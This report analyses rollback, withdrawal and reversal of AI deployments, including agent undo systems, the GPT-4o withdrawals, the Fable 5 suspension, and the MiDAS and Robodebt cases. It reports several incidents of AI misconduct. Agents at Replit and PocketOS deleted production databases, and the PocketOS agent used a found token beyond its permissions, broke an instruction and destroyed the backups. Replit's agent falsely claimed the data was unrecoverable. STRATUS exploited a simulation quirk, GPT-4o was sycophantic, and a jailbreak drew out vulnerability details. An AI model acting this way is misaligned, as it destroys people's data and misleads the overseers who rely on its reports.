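Suppose an agent enters a price of $19 instead of $190 at 9:00, and 40 customers place orders before staff notice at 11:00. Restoring the snapshot from just before 9:00 would correct the price but remove the orders, while the customers would still have their confirmations. Waghmare and Sufi show the same problem on a small scale. They undid an agent's work by removing a table it had added to a database, which also erased a row that someone else had since added to the table. The database looked the same as before the agent started, so the undo would have passed a simple comparison.

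To repair the damage, staff need to know who used the wrong price and what they did with it, which a log of changes alone does not show. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that rollback is the rarest capability it examined, and that rollback of external effects is rarer still. The vast majority of these systems cannot list the decisions that need repair after an agent acts on a false record.

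Sagas are especially exposed to this because each step takes effect before the task is complete. For example, someone may see that the hotel is full and book elsewhere minutes before the agent cancels its room. A transaction that holds back every change until the task is complete avoids this, but it makes people wait.

### Undo as a way to try again

Undo can also help an agent do its job. STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services, records the state of the service before each attempted repair. The agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the software calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines. If the score is no worse than before, the software keeps the changes. Otherwise, it reverses them, starting with the latest, and the agent can try something else.

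Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 simulated failures. It solved two with one attempt, three when it could retry without undoing the failed attempt, and nine when it could undo and retry. Retrying without undoing probably helped so little because each failed repair left the service in a worse state for the next one. The version that could undo and retry took about 14 minutes and cost $0.88 per problem, compared with just over a minute and $0.16 for a single attempt.

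On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved nine. In eight problems it took advantage of a quirk of the simulation, where restarting the affected components removed the faults. A real misconfiguration would still be there after a restart.

The guarantee that STRATUS never leaves a service worse off depends on the severity score. If no alert detects lost customer records, a repair that loses some can pass the check. The guarantee also does not cover the time before the undo. In one of the paper's examples, a bad repair doubles the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15, and customers would have had worse service in the meantime. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is hard to achieve when outside systems are involved.

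*POLAR* (2026) criticises STRATUS and SagaLLM for a different reason, that people can audit the rollback only after it has run. Most of the evidence also comes from simulations. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, found only one study with evidence on agent applications in real use.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on. The agent wrongly said that the database could not be restored, so anyone who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

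An agent can also destroy the backups, as happened at PocketOS in April 2026. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the company's programming agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with its credentials during a routine task. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume on Railway, the platform that hosted the company's data. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains. The token could also delete volumes, which the founder, Jer Crane, says he did not know.

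The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. He later confirmed that the data was back.

PocketOS had backups, but the agent could delete them with the same token as the database. Whatever is needed to undo an agent's actions must be outside its permissions, such as a copy in a separate account whose credentials the agent can't find. Instructions are not enough, because PocketOS's agent broke a standing instruction not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a design for repairing software in which a separate program checks the agents' requests, as GitHub does. The design limits those requests to seven kinds of action.

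A rehearsal would probably have exposed the problem at PocketOS. If staff had deleted a dummy volume and tried to restore it, they would have found that its backups were deleted too. A rehearsal also shows how long a restore takes and whether the copy is complete. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes another case, from July 2026, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and the backups saved only part of the data.

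The two agents made opposite mistakes about what was reversible. Replit's agent said that recoverable data was lost, while PocketOS's agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. People also find reversibility hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry that rates how reversible 536 agent tools are. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, his ratings matched the registry's for only 75 of 148 tools, and he rated 67 of the others as harder to undo. A company should therefore rely on a restore process it has tested, not on an agent's claim or a label about whether an action can be undone.

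### Does a good undo make people careless?

If people know they can undo an agent's mistakes, they may give it more power and check it less. miclchen expects people to grant wider access once they can stop an agent's actions before they take effect, and considers this a benefit because the agent becomes more useful. Whether it is a benefit depends on how much less careful people become.

There is little direct evidence on whether being able to undo an agent's actions makes the people in charge less careful. The experiments with STRATUS, Cordon and RAC measured only what the agents did. STRATUS does show that undo leads to more attempts. It retried at least once in more than 80% of the 13 problems and at least five times in more than 30%. Retrying worked well in a simulation with a reliable undo. But if each undo had a 1% chance of leaving damage behind, undoing nine failed attempts would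 leave damage about 9% of the time.

The support-agent example shows roughly how much carelessness an undo window can make up for. The 30-day window reduced the expected loss from a wrong deletion from $2,000 to $109.50, so the agent would have to make about 18 times as many errors to cancel the benefit. But this assumes that staff still reverse 95% of the errors in time. If they relax and reverse only half, the expected loss rises to $1,005, and about twice as many errors would cancel the benefit.

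Undoing an agent's mistakes can also hide how often it makes them. If staff cancel every wrong refund in time, the company loses almost nothing, and the agent may look ready to work with less supervision. To prevent this, the company should count each cancelled refund as an error when deciding how much autonomy to give the agent.

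## What does it take to withdraw a model that people already use?

A company that runs its own model can withdraw it far more easily than it can undo an agent's actions, because it only has to send users' requests to a different model. Withdrawal becomes difficult when people have come to rely on the model. OpenAI has withdrawn a version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT users three times. It made the first withdrawal in April 2025 because users had complained about that version. When it made the second in August 2025, users complained about losing the model. The third began in February 2026 and is due to finish in January 2027.

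### The flattering update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. To make an update, it scores the model's responses with several reward signals and trains the model to give more responses like those that score well.

OpenAI put the April 2025 update through several checks. Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Safety tests could stop a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for faults such as deception mainly to track progress. Expert testers also talked to the model. Finally, a small number of users tried it, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of responses and how they used it.

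None of these checks measured flattery. The user test was especially weak because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get better ratings of that kind. If that training made the model flatter people, the flattery would tend to look like an improvement in the test. In its first account of the episode, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which can miss the harm when someone enjoys a compliment on the first day but is worse off for it after a month.

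The testers who had doubts mainly worried about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance but had not yet made their work part of the launch process. So it had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good metrics, and it relied on the metrics, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The update had reached everyone by Friday 25 April, and OpenAI began the rollback on Monday. The rollback took about a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. In the harm-before-stop formula, exposure was 100% for about three days and then fell during the fourth.

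OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the user test looks good, and to add sycophancy to its pre-launch tests. It also planned an extra trial with volunteers for some releases, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The first promise could delay good releases. Nobody outside the company can tell how many, because OpenAI has not said how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

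### When users wanted the old model back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the menu that let ChatGPT users choose older models. Willison (2025) noted that consumer accounts had no deprecation period, the time between announcing a model's retirement and removing it. Old conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Brings Back Fan-Favorite GPT-4o After a Massive User Revolt*, paying customers had built their professional and creative work around several models with different strengths. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes how complaints quickly filled a question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

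The next day, Altman said in an update reproduced by Willison (2025) that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to offer older models. By 12 August, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o by default for all paying users and added a setting that brought back three other models. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

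OpenAI could do this quickly because it had not switched GPT-4o off. Developers were still using it through the API, the connection that lets other companies' software call OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had retired the model everywhere on 7 August, meeting the protesters' demands would have been much harder.

Some of the anger may have had little to do with GPT-4o. On launch day, the component that routes requests between versions of GPT-5 broke for several hours, and Altman admitted that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". But OpenAI (2026) later said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred the model's warmth and conversational style.

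Launching GPT-5 and removing GPT-4o were separate decisions, and only the second caused this problem. OpenAI could have offered GPT-5 to everyone on the first day and kept the older models available for a few months. Running more models at once would have cost more money, but the company would have learned who still depended on which model before it removed any.

### A retirement in stages

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice, which may not count as "plenty". By then, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. Even so, 0.1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be 500,000 people. If OpenAI counted all users, the share was higher among subscribers, because only they had regained access to the model.

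This time OpenAI had prepared replacements, with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 offering more warmth and a choice of tones. It also ended access in steps:

- **13 February 2026:** GPT-4o left ChatGPT for most users.
- **17 February:** Developers lost the API version that matched ChatGPT's, three months after OpenAI had told them.
- **3 April:** Organisations lost GPT-4o in their Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that these move automatically to the closest newer model.
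- **23 October:** The date that OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives for the end of the original May 2024 version in the API, with six months' notice.
- **14 January 2027:** OpenAI plans to switch off the last two GPT-4o versions in its standard API.

OpenAI says it gives developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. For the last two versions it gave three months, without stating a reason. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data stop working on the same day. OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs for this kind of training on 6 January, so a customer who notices the loss on the 14th can't train a replacement this way.

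Suppose a company moves its support assistant from GPT-4o to the recommended successor in December and finds in February that the new model handles refunds badly. The company can't return to GPT-4o unless it has arranged dedicated capacity with OpenAI, which some developers may be able to do.

Users' attachment to a model can itself be a reason to withdraw it. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. It presents the suits as a reason for GPT-4o's retirement, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only low usage and better replacements. If the allegations are true, the people the model harmed most may include some of those who most wanted to keep it.

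### Why withdrawal gets harder with time

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) predicted that withdrawing a model would get harder as more people adopted it and used it for more sensitive work. It describes two early withdrawals. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it produced toxic messages, and Meta pulled Galactica, which made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. By contrast, GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for about 15 months when OpenAI removed it in August 2025.

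Suppose, using invented figures, that a faulty model does $100 of harm a day in each product that uses it. If the supplier withdraws the model, each product is down for two days while its owner switches to another, at a cost of $500 a day. Withdrawal therefore costs $1,000 per product, so it is better than leaving the faulty model running if a repair would take more than ten days.

That answer is the same for 100 products and for 10,000, because the cost of withdrawal grows in proportion to the harm. But if switching takes 20 days instead of two, withdrawal costs $10,000 per product and is worthwhile only if the repair would take more than 100 days. So for society, the number of users matters less than how much each one depends on the model. The supplier may see it differently, since a withdrawal that angers 10,000 customers at once could threaten its business.

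Suppliers can shorten switching times by offering a substitute that works with the same software. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes another method, moving organisations to the newest models by default but letting them turn older ones back on for a limited period.

### Fable 5 goes dark

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

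On Friday at 5:21pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not give details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), who was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute, lost access at 9:59pm, just over four and a half hours after the order arrived. The error message directed him to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover.

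A report by Amazon researchers led to the recall of Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in showing that the danger was small.

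The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, after about 18 days, though with several changes:

- **A new filter.** Anthropic trained another classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses. According to the company, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.
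- **A limit on use.** Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and then had to pay separately. Anthropic extended the deadline to 12 July after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).
- **Promises to the government.** Anthropic committed itself to earlier government testing of its most capable models, fast reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

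Some customers thought the restored product was worse. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a group called BridgeMind reran its coding tests and the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, which the group blamed on the filter handing too many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified those results, but Anthropic acknowledges that the filter raises false alarms. Ending a suspension therefore does not necessarily give users back the product they had. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

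The suspension would probably have done more damage if it had come a year later. Fable 5 was three days old, and many customers could go back to models they had been using earlier that week. A huge number of people had access to it, but few of them could have built much on it by then.

### From blocking one user to shutting down

A company that finds a fault in a model usually has milder options than withdrawing it. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sort these options into five groups, which a company can combine.

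| Type of restriction | Examples in the framework | Use in the later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block certain users, or keep only an approved list | Mythos 5 returned first to approved US organisations |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Fable 5 returned with a weekly cap, though Anthropic did not call it a safety measure |
| Capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the model's memory of a conversation | Fable 5 returned with a new filter |
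| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, limit the tools a model can reach | No new restriction in these cases |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut the power, destroy it | OpenAI removed the April update; Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025 was also a market removal, but OpenAI did it to simplify its product, not because of a fault. The system-prompt change in April doesn't fit neatly into any of the groups, but it was closest to a capability restriction because it steered the model away from a behaviour without removing the cause.

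In the Fable 5 case, the order restricted users, but it became a shutdown because Anthropic could not tell which users it applied to. O'Brien and colleagues had noted that companies may need identity checks to restrict groups of users, especially people who reach a model through someone else's product. Those checks reduce privacy and require effort for every customer, but without them a company may have to cut off many other users to stop one.

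The framework has four phases, adapted from cybersecurity. In the **preparation** phase, a company works out what could go wrong, which signs should trigger a restriction and who may order it. It also agrees with customers on what they will use if the model is restricted. During **monitoring**, the company looks for those signs and separates real incidents from false alarms. In the **execution** phase, it first contains the harm, for example by closing an account, and then repairs the cause. During **recovery**, it tests the repair, decides whether the model may return, compensates customers and finds out why earlier checks missed the problem.

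In April 2025, OpenAI was weakest at preparation, because it had no test for sycophancy that could have halted the release. It changed the prompt to contain the problem and published a frank review within a week. In June 2026, Anthropic had a substitute ready but no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone acts. It is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find.

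O'Brien and colleagues also want companies to decide in advance who can act at night. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model starts giving unrelated answers at 1am. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once more than 3% of responses are unsatisfactory, and the head of the security team then shuts the model down completely while the chief executive is asleep. They suggest a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for shutdown, since false alarms also harm customers.

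Companies have several reasons not to restrict or withdraw a model. Withdrawal can break customers' products, damage the supplier's reputation and reduce revenue, some of it permanently if customers move to a competitor. A supplier may face legal claims if its contracts don't allow it to restrict the model. A cautious company may also lose ground to rivals that keep similar models on sale. Anthropic faced this risk in June, when GPT-5.5 remained available. O'Brien and colleagues add that competition may lead companies to release models too early and rely on correcting them later. A company that stops a model before its public release avoids most of these problems because no customer depends on it yet.

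The proposed framework includes contracts that allow restrictions, service credits for customers, and perhaps a shared fund, like those in shipping, that covers part of the loss when a company has to withdraw a model. None of this has been tested much. The framework relies on imagined examples, concerns catastrophic risks, and applies only to models that the developer still controls.

### What the law can require

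The EU AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it. Withdrawal means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting it back from the organisations that have it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. The two differ little for a model on the provider's own servers, since switching it off does both. But withdrawing software doesn't stop copies already installed on customers' computers from working.

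Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system, as appropriate, if they have reason to think it violates the Act. National authorities can also order a correction, withdrawal or recall, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. These duties take effect later than the rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

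The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it may ask a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can hold talks with the provider first and make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have used these powers to have a model withdrawn, so it is hard to say how fast it would act or how much evidence it would want.

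The American order against Fable 5 was quick, but an export control is a poorly targeted response to a jailbreak. As written, the order would have let any American keep using the jailbreak while barring a French hospital from ordinary use of the model. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be transparent, set out in statute, and based on technical facts. The European procedure is closer to that, though it is unclear whether it could stop a dangerous model within hours.

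*Statement 35* of Australia's technical standard for AI in government requires agencies that use AI systems to introduce them in phases, for example by splitting traffic between the old version and the new one. Agencies must also verify that a system is ready, which typically includes understanding what automatic model updates would do and whether the agency can turn them off. *Statement 36* recommends, but does not require, that agencies be able to return to the last stable version, automatically for critical failures they have defined in advance and after a human decision for others. In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) announced an *Agentic AI addendum*, which extends the standard to agents and calls for kill switches and a way to restore the last known safe state.

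An agency whose last stable version uses GPT-4o through OpenAI's standard API will need a different one by 14 January 2027.

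## What does it cost an organisation to go back after reorganising around an AI system?

A company that has replaced most of its customer-service staff with an AI assistant can usually switch the assistant off within minutes, but it then needs people to answer its customers. Some of the old staff will have left, and those who stayed may be out of practice. The company may also have ended its contract with the call centre that used to help at busy times. If the assistant has been making decisions, such as refusing refunds, somebody has to reopen them.

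These costs grow until someone notices the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company with 100 support staff installs an assistant and stops replacing people who leave. About 2% leave each month, and recruiting and training a replacement costs $10,000. Switching the assistant off costs $1,000 at any time. If the company goes back after three months, it must also hire about six people, for about $60,000. After a year it must hire 21 or 22, for about $215,000. If it had dismissed half its staff on the first day, replacing them would have cost $500,000 from the start.

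A delay in detecting a problem therefore increases both the harm done before the system is stopped and the cost of rolling back here. The later replacements will probably cost more than the earlier ones, since fewer experienced people remain to train them.

### Two companies that hired people back

Commonwealth Bank of Australia put a voice bot on its customer enquiries line and announced in late July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs. According to ITPro, the bank justified the cuts by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. After its members said calls were not falling, the Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that calls had risen and managers were arranging overtime.

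On 21 August the bank apologised and said the 45 roles were not redundant after all. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* reports that staff could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave. This probably cost about as little as such a reversal can, because the bank acted less than a month after announcing the cuts and could offer people their own jobs back instead of recruiting and training new staff.

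The employees whose jobs were at risk also supplied the evidence that the bank had made a mistake. If they had already left, the union would have had fewer members taking calls who could tell it what was happening. Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week was a weak reason for the cuts. It works out to about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 people, which seems few for a call centre.

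Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, took much longer to change course. In February 2024 it claimed that its AI assistant could do the work of 700 customer-service agents. Gizmodo reports that the assistant handled two-thirds of customer conversations in its first month, while MarketBeat puts its share at 75%. Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year. According to MarketBeat, its headcount fell by 22% to 3,500, mostly because Klarna did not replace people who left. Gizmodo reports a larger drop, from 3,800 to 2,000.

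On 8 May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company was hiring people for customer service again (Shibu, 2025, *Klarna Is Hiring Customer Service Agents After AI Couldn’t Cut It*). He explained that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality (Fortune, 2025). Klarna could count conversations and savings within a month of the launch, but it took about 15 months to say publicly that quality had suffered.

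Klarna returned to a different arrangement from the one it had left. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which freelancers log in, as Uber drivers do, and work remotely. Siemiatkowski hoped these freelancers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents that Klarna was still paying other companies to provide. Klarna had therefore never stopped using people, which must have made its return easier. A spokesperson told Fortune that, apart from the freelancers, the company would still not replace employees who left.

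Neither company appears to have published what its reversal cost. Both cases became news because the companies had to admit a mistake, so they don't show how often companies regret this kind of change.

### Reopening past decisions

Someone whom a government has wrongly accused of fraud may need a lawyer, while a customer who gets a poor answer from a bot can call again. Two automated public systems, Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt, show what it takes to reopen such government decisions. Both predate current AI and made decisions by comparing records and applying programmed rules, without a language model.

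Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million system, to decide fraud cases in October 2013. By August 2015, it had produced fraud findings in 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people (Michigan Building Trades, *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*, 2017). The state took money from people's wages and tax refunds, and some people lost their homes (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

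Reports give several error rates for MiDAS because they count different things:

- **93%** is the rate in the state's first review, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* adds that it applies to findings that no person had reviewed.
- **92%** is the share of appeals in which the fraud finding did not stand, according to the state auditor. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this figure may overstate the rate for everyone.
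- **85%** is the share of accusations that the agency reversed in its full review.

Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the auditor found the agency had not properly notified the people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. This deprived the agency of its best source of information about mistakes, because with so many errors, appeals should have exposed the fault quickly.

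The agency also used MiDAS to search six years of old claims, some of them from 2007. Starting with 1% of new claims would not have limited the harm from this search. Any organisation that runs a new system over its archives has the same problem, because the system can make years' worth of wrong decisions in a short time.

The agency finished reviewing the automatic findings two years after it stopped making them. At one hour per case, 62,784 cases would take one person about 35 years of full-time work. The agency refunded $20.8 million, and in October 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a 2015 lawsuit. Without review and legal costs, these payments total nearly the price of MiDAS.

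A court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped. It covers only people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, because of a court ruling described in State of Michigan (2022). Carr says that many of the people affected still fail credit checks.

Michigan was still running MiDAS in 2022 and had removed only its power to make fraud findings automatically. A company can similarly go back to requiring human approval for one type of action that an agent takes.

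Australia's government ran Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost their job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$6,500. Anyone who could not explain the difference received a debt.

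*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment (Beach, 2026), reports that the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The court did not calculate an error rate. The government admitted that it had no legal basis for debts that relied only on averaging, so all of those debts were legally invalid. When officials recalculated the debts by other means, they found that some people owed at least as much as the government had collected from them.

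Finding the fault accounted for little of the delay in stopping the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the launch, that income averaging might not comply with the law. By the end of 2016 the public was criticising the scheme heavily, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. A tribunal also repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for debts. The government still continued the scheme for almost three more years. Better monitoring would not have helped much, because the people who could have stopped the scheme already had the warnings.

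A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later estimated that Robodebt had cost the government a net A$565 million. The transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* quotes the commission's figures of A$971 million to set up, run, suspend and wind back the scheme, against A$406 million in savings. AAP reports that the scheme was supposed to save A$4.7 billion.

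Since the commission reported in July 2023, the net cost has risen to as much as A$1.1 billion, because the Federal Court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million in June 2026. Up to A$60 million of that settlement is for administering the payments. Reuters (2025) gives a total of A$2.4 billion for repayment and compensation, but this seems to include about A$1 billion of cancelled debts that nobody had paid. By the time of an earlier A$112 million settlement, the government had also refunded A$707.9 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government should never have had that money, so returning it was not a new loss to the country, but the work of identifying whom to repay was.

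The administrator expects to pay the last individual claims by the end of July 2028. By then, undoing Robodebt will have taken eight years and eight months, twice as long as the scheme ran. Some of the harm is permanent. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the settlement includes payments to people who became mentally ill after losing someone in this way.

Robodebt began as a pilot, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. But the government had already counted on A$1.7 billion in savings over five years in its May 2015 budget from a package of measures, most of it from Robodebt. This probably made the scheme hard to stop after the pilot, whatever the results.

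### Deploy now, run a pilot or wait

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company's choice between deploying AI fully, running a pilot and waiting. The model adapts Dixit and Pindyck's investment theory, so it accounts for option value. The paper is purely theoretical. Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI.

The model covers two periods, here called years. A company's yearly benefit from AI is its own ability to use AI multiplied by the quality of the AI available. Leaving out discounting, the model uses these quantities:

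- *m* is the quality of AI this year, and *M* is its quality next year, which nobody knows yet.
- *k*₀ is the company's ability to use AI today. It rises to *k*₁ after a pilot or *k*₂ after a year of full deployment.
- *I* is the cost of full deployment, which the company can't recover.
- *p* is the cost of a pilot.
- *ρ* is the share of next year's improvement that a system installed today can use without another installation.

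The three choices are then worth

*deploy now* = *k*₀*m* − *I* + *k*₂[*m* + *ρ*(average *M* − *m*)]

*pilot* = −*p* + average of (*k*₁*M* − *I*, or 0 if that is negative)

*wait* = average of (*k*₀*M* − *I*, or 0 if that is negative)

A company that runs a pilot or waits can still decline to deploy next year, so its second-year result can't fall below zero. Deploying now earns something this year but commits the company to the system.

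The following example is in millions of dollars and takes most of its values from Tewari's illustration. AI quality is 1 today and will be either 1 or 3 next year, with equal probability. Deployment costs 2 and a pilot costs 0.12. The company's ability is 0.8, and rises to 1.2 after a pilot or 1.0 after a year of deployment. A system installed today can use only 20% of any improvement.

Deploying now costs 2 and earns 0.8 this year and an average of 1.2 next year, so it breaks even. After a pilot, the company deploys only if AI has improved, in which case it gains 1.2 × 3 − 2 = 1.6. The average gain is 0.8, or 0.68 after paying for the pilot. A company that waits gains 0.4 if AI improves and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.2. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

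| Case (values in $ million) | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.00 | **0.68** | 0.20 |
| An installed system can use 90% of improvements | **0.70** | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| The pilot teaches nothing useful for later | 0.00 | 0.08 | **0.20** |
| AI quality will certainly be 2 next year | 0.00 | **0.28** | 0.00 |
| AI quality will be 2 or 4 next year | 0.20 | **1.48** | 0.60 |
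| The company must deploy after the pilot | 0.00 | **0.28** | 0.20 |

Deploying now is best if the installed system is easy enough to upgrade, which in the example means it can use more than 88% of improvements. A large benefit in the first year also favours deploying now, because waiting or running a pilot would give it up. A pilot is better than waiting if what the company learns adds more value to next year's decision than the pilot costs. In the example, the lessons add 0.60 and the pilot costs 0.12. Waiting is best if deployment isn't yet worthwhile and a pilot would teach the company nothing it could use with a later model.

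Faster progress can be a reason to postpone full deployment. If next year's AI is one unit better either way, deploying fully now gains only 0.2 from the improvement, because the installed system can use so little of it, while running a pilot gains 0.8.

The last row is closest to Robodebt. If the company must deploy regardless of what the pilot shows, the pilot is worth 0.28 instead of 0.68. The company still benefits from what it has learned, but it can no longer decide against deploying, an option that was worth 0.40. The pilot is also worth 0.28 when next year's AI quality is certain, because the company has nothing to find out before deciding. Tewari recommends settling in advance which results will lead to deployment and which will end the pilot.

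The model leaves out the cost of going back. Deployed AI always earns something in it, so no company wants its old staff back. This report extends the model by first assuming that an installed system could use every improvement, which makes deploying now worth 0.80 and a pilot 0.68. It then adds a 5% chance that the assistant turns out after a year to serve customers worse than the staff did, and assumes that a pilot would reveal this too. If going back is free, deploying now is worth 0.70 and a pilot 0.64. If rehiring and retraining cost 2, as much as the installation, deploying now is worth only 0.60. The pilot is the better choice once going back costs more than 1.2.

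### Does a pilot teach enough?

A company can also be too cautious. If a few employees try an assistant while everyone else works as before, it may learn little about how the work would have to change, and it gains almost none of the benefit in the meantime. Tewari acknowledges that full deployment may teach a company more than a pilot, but his illustration, like the example above, assumes that a pilot adds twice as much to the company's ability.

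The result depends heavily on this assumption. If the two figures are swapped, so that deployment adds 0.4 and a pilot 0.2, deploying now is best once the installed system can use 32% of improvements, rather than 88%. If a pilot adds only 0.1, deploying now is slightly better even when the system can use only 20% of improvements, by 0.24 to 0.23.

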